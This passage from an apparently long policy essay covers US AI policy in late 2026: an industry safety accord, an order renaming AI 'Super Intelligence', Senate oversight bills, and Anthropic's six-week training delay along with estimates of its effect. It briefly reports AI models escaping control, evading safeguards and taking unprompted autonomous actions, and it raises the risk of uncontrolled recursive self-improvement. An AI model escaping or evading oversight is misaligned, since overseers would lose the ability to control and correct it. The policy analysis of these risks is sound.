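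The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety. Eleven days earlier, chatbot subscribers had sued several of the same companies over an alleged agreement to slow down, so the companies' lawyers probably welcomed meetings that had a president's approval. But a president's signature does not exempt companies from the Sherman Act, and the agreement was to meet about safety standards. An agreement on pace, the second step of Amodei's September plan, was as legally risky as before.

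The participants disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei told reporters that the accord was "a start", according to Basu, while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies over regulating them. The text is compatible with both views because it mentions that Congress or regulators might eventually make the measures binding.

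The accord is a fair response to the summer's break-ins, at least on paper. Its first layer names the failure that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed. It is a much weaker response to Amodei's essay. He wanted evaluators to have roughly the same access as an employee, but the accord calls for an outside auditor without specifying how much that auditor may see.

### A new name for AI and for Stanley's office

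Trump signed the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) the same day. It tells the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", and not to "acknowledge" the old terms. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out that the order sets no date for the switch and does not require agencies to change documents already issued. Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to send him a draft law defining the new term.

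Until Congress passes such a law, "super intelligence" has the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. This includes spam filters. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability, which no one has built. The two meanings could cause confusion in arguments about a slowdown. Some campaigners want to ban superintelligence in the researchers' sense, but a ban that used the order's definition would outlaw much modern software.

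The order does not affect the pace of development either. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials presented the new name as a way to keep the government focused on accelerating the technology to counter America's adversaries. Agencies were slow to adopt it. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some still wrote "AI" more than two months later. Trump defended the term again on 4 December but added that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be "a little bit careful", although he had dismissed such fears in September.

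In November the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office. Stanley, who still heads it, called the change "a clear signal of where the Department of War is going" and promised that existing programmes and partnerships would continue uninterrupted. He made no promises about the pace of frontier development, which his office does not control.

The renaming raised questions about who was in charge of what. The office redesigned its website and removed most of the details about its structure and priorities. By late November the leadership page listed only Stanley and his deputy, Andrew Mapes. When Vincent asked who was running the Maven Smart System, Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm a name. An anonymous source told her that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer held the job and that several other senior posts were empty.

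Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI company, said reorganising is normal but that who runs a programme like Maven "isn't a minor detail". Soldiers and members of Congress need to know whom to ask when the software picks a bad target. If the source is right about the empty posts, there is also reason to doubt that the supply of new models is what holds the Pentagon back, because an office short of managers will struggle to use even its current models well. One anonymous source is weak evidence that the posts are empty, though the Pentagon could have settled the matter by publishing a list of names.

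### Proposals in Congress

In early October, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would have the Pentagon watch its AI suppliers more closely. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), the defense secretary would have 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions.

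Those companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights and how they protect them. They would also have to disclose break-ins, sabotage, cases in which a model evaded its safeguards, and "unprompted autonomous actions". They would report the theft of model weights and similar incidents within 72 hours of discovery, and serious flaws or worrying behaviour within seven days of determining that they were material. They would certify at least every 90 days that their information was still correct.

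OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, so the bill would probably cover it. The company would then have to report an escape like the one in September to the Pentagon within days. Anthropic signed a similar contract but has since lost most of the department's business, so it is less clear whether the bill would cover it. Blumenthal had complained in September that the Pentagon was avoiding responsibility for assessing rogue AI. The bill would at least give the department the information it needs to make such an assessment.

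The two sponsors gave different reasons. Gillibrand said the Pentagon was deploying very powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Banks wanted to stop insiders and foreign spies from stealing the technology, and to preserve America's "critical AI advantage". Banks started from a view close to Stanley's, and it led him to support more oversight of the companies. Someone who thinks the United States must stay ahead has good reason to care whether a supplier can secure its model weights and control its models.

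Two weeks later the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, published *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). It asked Congress to write guardrails into the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, so that the Pentagon protects safety, ethics and its legal obligations as it develops AI for military use. That bill is a sensible choice because Congress has passed a defence authorization act every year for more than six decades, while stand-alone AI bills often stall. Hegseth's "Barrier Removal Board" also could not waive a rule set in statute.

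Some evidence suggests that such rules are needed. Vincent cites research in which AI models, acting as military decision-makers under time pressure, leaned towards rapid escalation and pre-emptive strikes. The Pentagon answers that it has to use AI to make decisions faster because its opponents are doing the same. Both can be true, in which case commanders need a rule about which decisions they may speed up.

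Guardrails of this kind concern how the armed forces use AI. Like the Senate bill, they would leave companies free to train new models as fast as they liked, so someone who agrees with Stanley that AI should not be slowed could vote for both.

### Anthropic's delay of 30 November

The next real slowdown came from Anthropic. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time. Most of the extra time was to go into protecting the model's weights and improving its alignment.

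Neither an incident nor a credible worry about one prompted Anthropic to delay training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI's two pauses had both followed an escape. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

The delay covers one training run. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Anthropic also took some other steps that might slow it down:

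- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable ones.
- It is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, according to a reader's comment on StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

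Amodei did not make any of this conditional on what China or his American competitors did. He still rejected a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", and the first reason he gave was that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also opposed loosening export controls. So he shares Stanley's fear of falling behind, but thinks whoever is ahead can slow down somewhat without losing the lead.

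He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. That is plausible for Anthropic's business, since the company had gone public less than two weeks earlier and investors usually dislike product delays. The United States as a whole gave up less, because the national lead depends on whichever American company has the best model. If Google or OpenAI keeps training, Anthropic's delay reduces that lead only by as much as its new model would have been ahead of theirs.

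The Pentagon was in a weak position to complain about this delay because it had already moved most of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. The exception is the NSA's use of Mythos, and a later successor to that model could matter for hacking.

Amodei also proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block a release or a training run that poses an unacceptable risk. Its most specific limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly better model to improve future ones. The aim is to prevent recursive self-improvement without human control. Support for that aim had spread beyond Amodei's side. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Zuckerberg's Meta, wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement",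 as Giella reported.

### How much time the delay buys

The day after the essay appeared, the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would push back dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect.

The gap between six weeks and three days comes mostly from the assumption that research and development continue. While the big run waits, Anthropic's researchers can keep testing ideas and improving their methods, and the run may be better designed as a result. Delaying one model by six weeks therefore hardly delays the research needed for the next. A delay that also stopped research would set Anthropic back much further.

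Lifland's other estimates make the same point. "Takeoff" here is the period in which AI takes over AI research and speeds it up.

| Measure | Assumption | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | Research and development continue | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using a new model for research | Kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
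| 60- to 90-day wait | In force from January 2027 and applied to every small improvement | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

The waiting periods have a larger effect because they act on the feedback loop itself each time a better model appears. All these figures are middle values from very wide ranges, and they rest on a forecast of how quickly AI will automate research, which is the most disputed part of the subject. The number of days also does not measure improvements in security and alignment, which are what Anthropic said it wanted. Six weeks of good security work could be very valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same date.

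Security also matters to the Pentagon's argument, because a theft of model weights could wipe out the American lead in models. If that lead is 6.5 months, a delay that shortened it by a month and a half would be worthwhile, in months of lead alone, if it cut the chance of such a theft by about 23 percentage points. A delay that shortened the lead by three days would need to cut that chance by only 1.5 points. Nobody knows how much Anthropic's work reduces the chance of theft, but 1.5 points is a small reduction to require. An official who cared only about staying ahead of China could reasonably have asked for this delay.

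### Too short to test the claim

The pauses were too short to show whether a slowdown helps China. Testers disagree by a month or more about how far ahead the United States is, so their measurements would not detect the effect of OpenAI's eleven-day pause or Anthropic's three-day pause. The pauses also fell at different times, so they provide no evidence of what happens when the leading American companies slow down together.

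The pauses count against the broadest reading of Stanley's remark, in which any unilateral slowdown is disarmament. The Pentagon kept every model it was using, and OpenAI resumed training when it was ready. The pauses also weaken the belief that commercial pressure prevents a company from holding back alone, though these companies gave up little. People who want a slowdown will probably find the length of the pauses discouraging. Amodei hoped in September for an extra year or two. Reaching even one year would take roughly 120 to 180 delays of two to three days each.

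Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, without waiting for an agreement, partly to show China that the United States is serious. He then wants the United States to try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume development as slowly as they could without losing.

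Stanley's phrase fits this proposal best, since the United States would stop first and bargain afterwards. It differs from disarmament because the companies could restart. Its main weakness is how long a deal could take. Even the modest 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons took a year to negotiate, and the United States would probably lose its whole lead if it halted completely for that long while China kept its normal speed.
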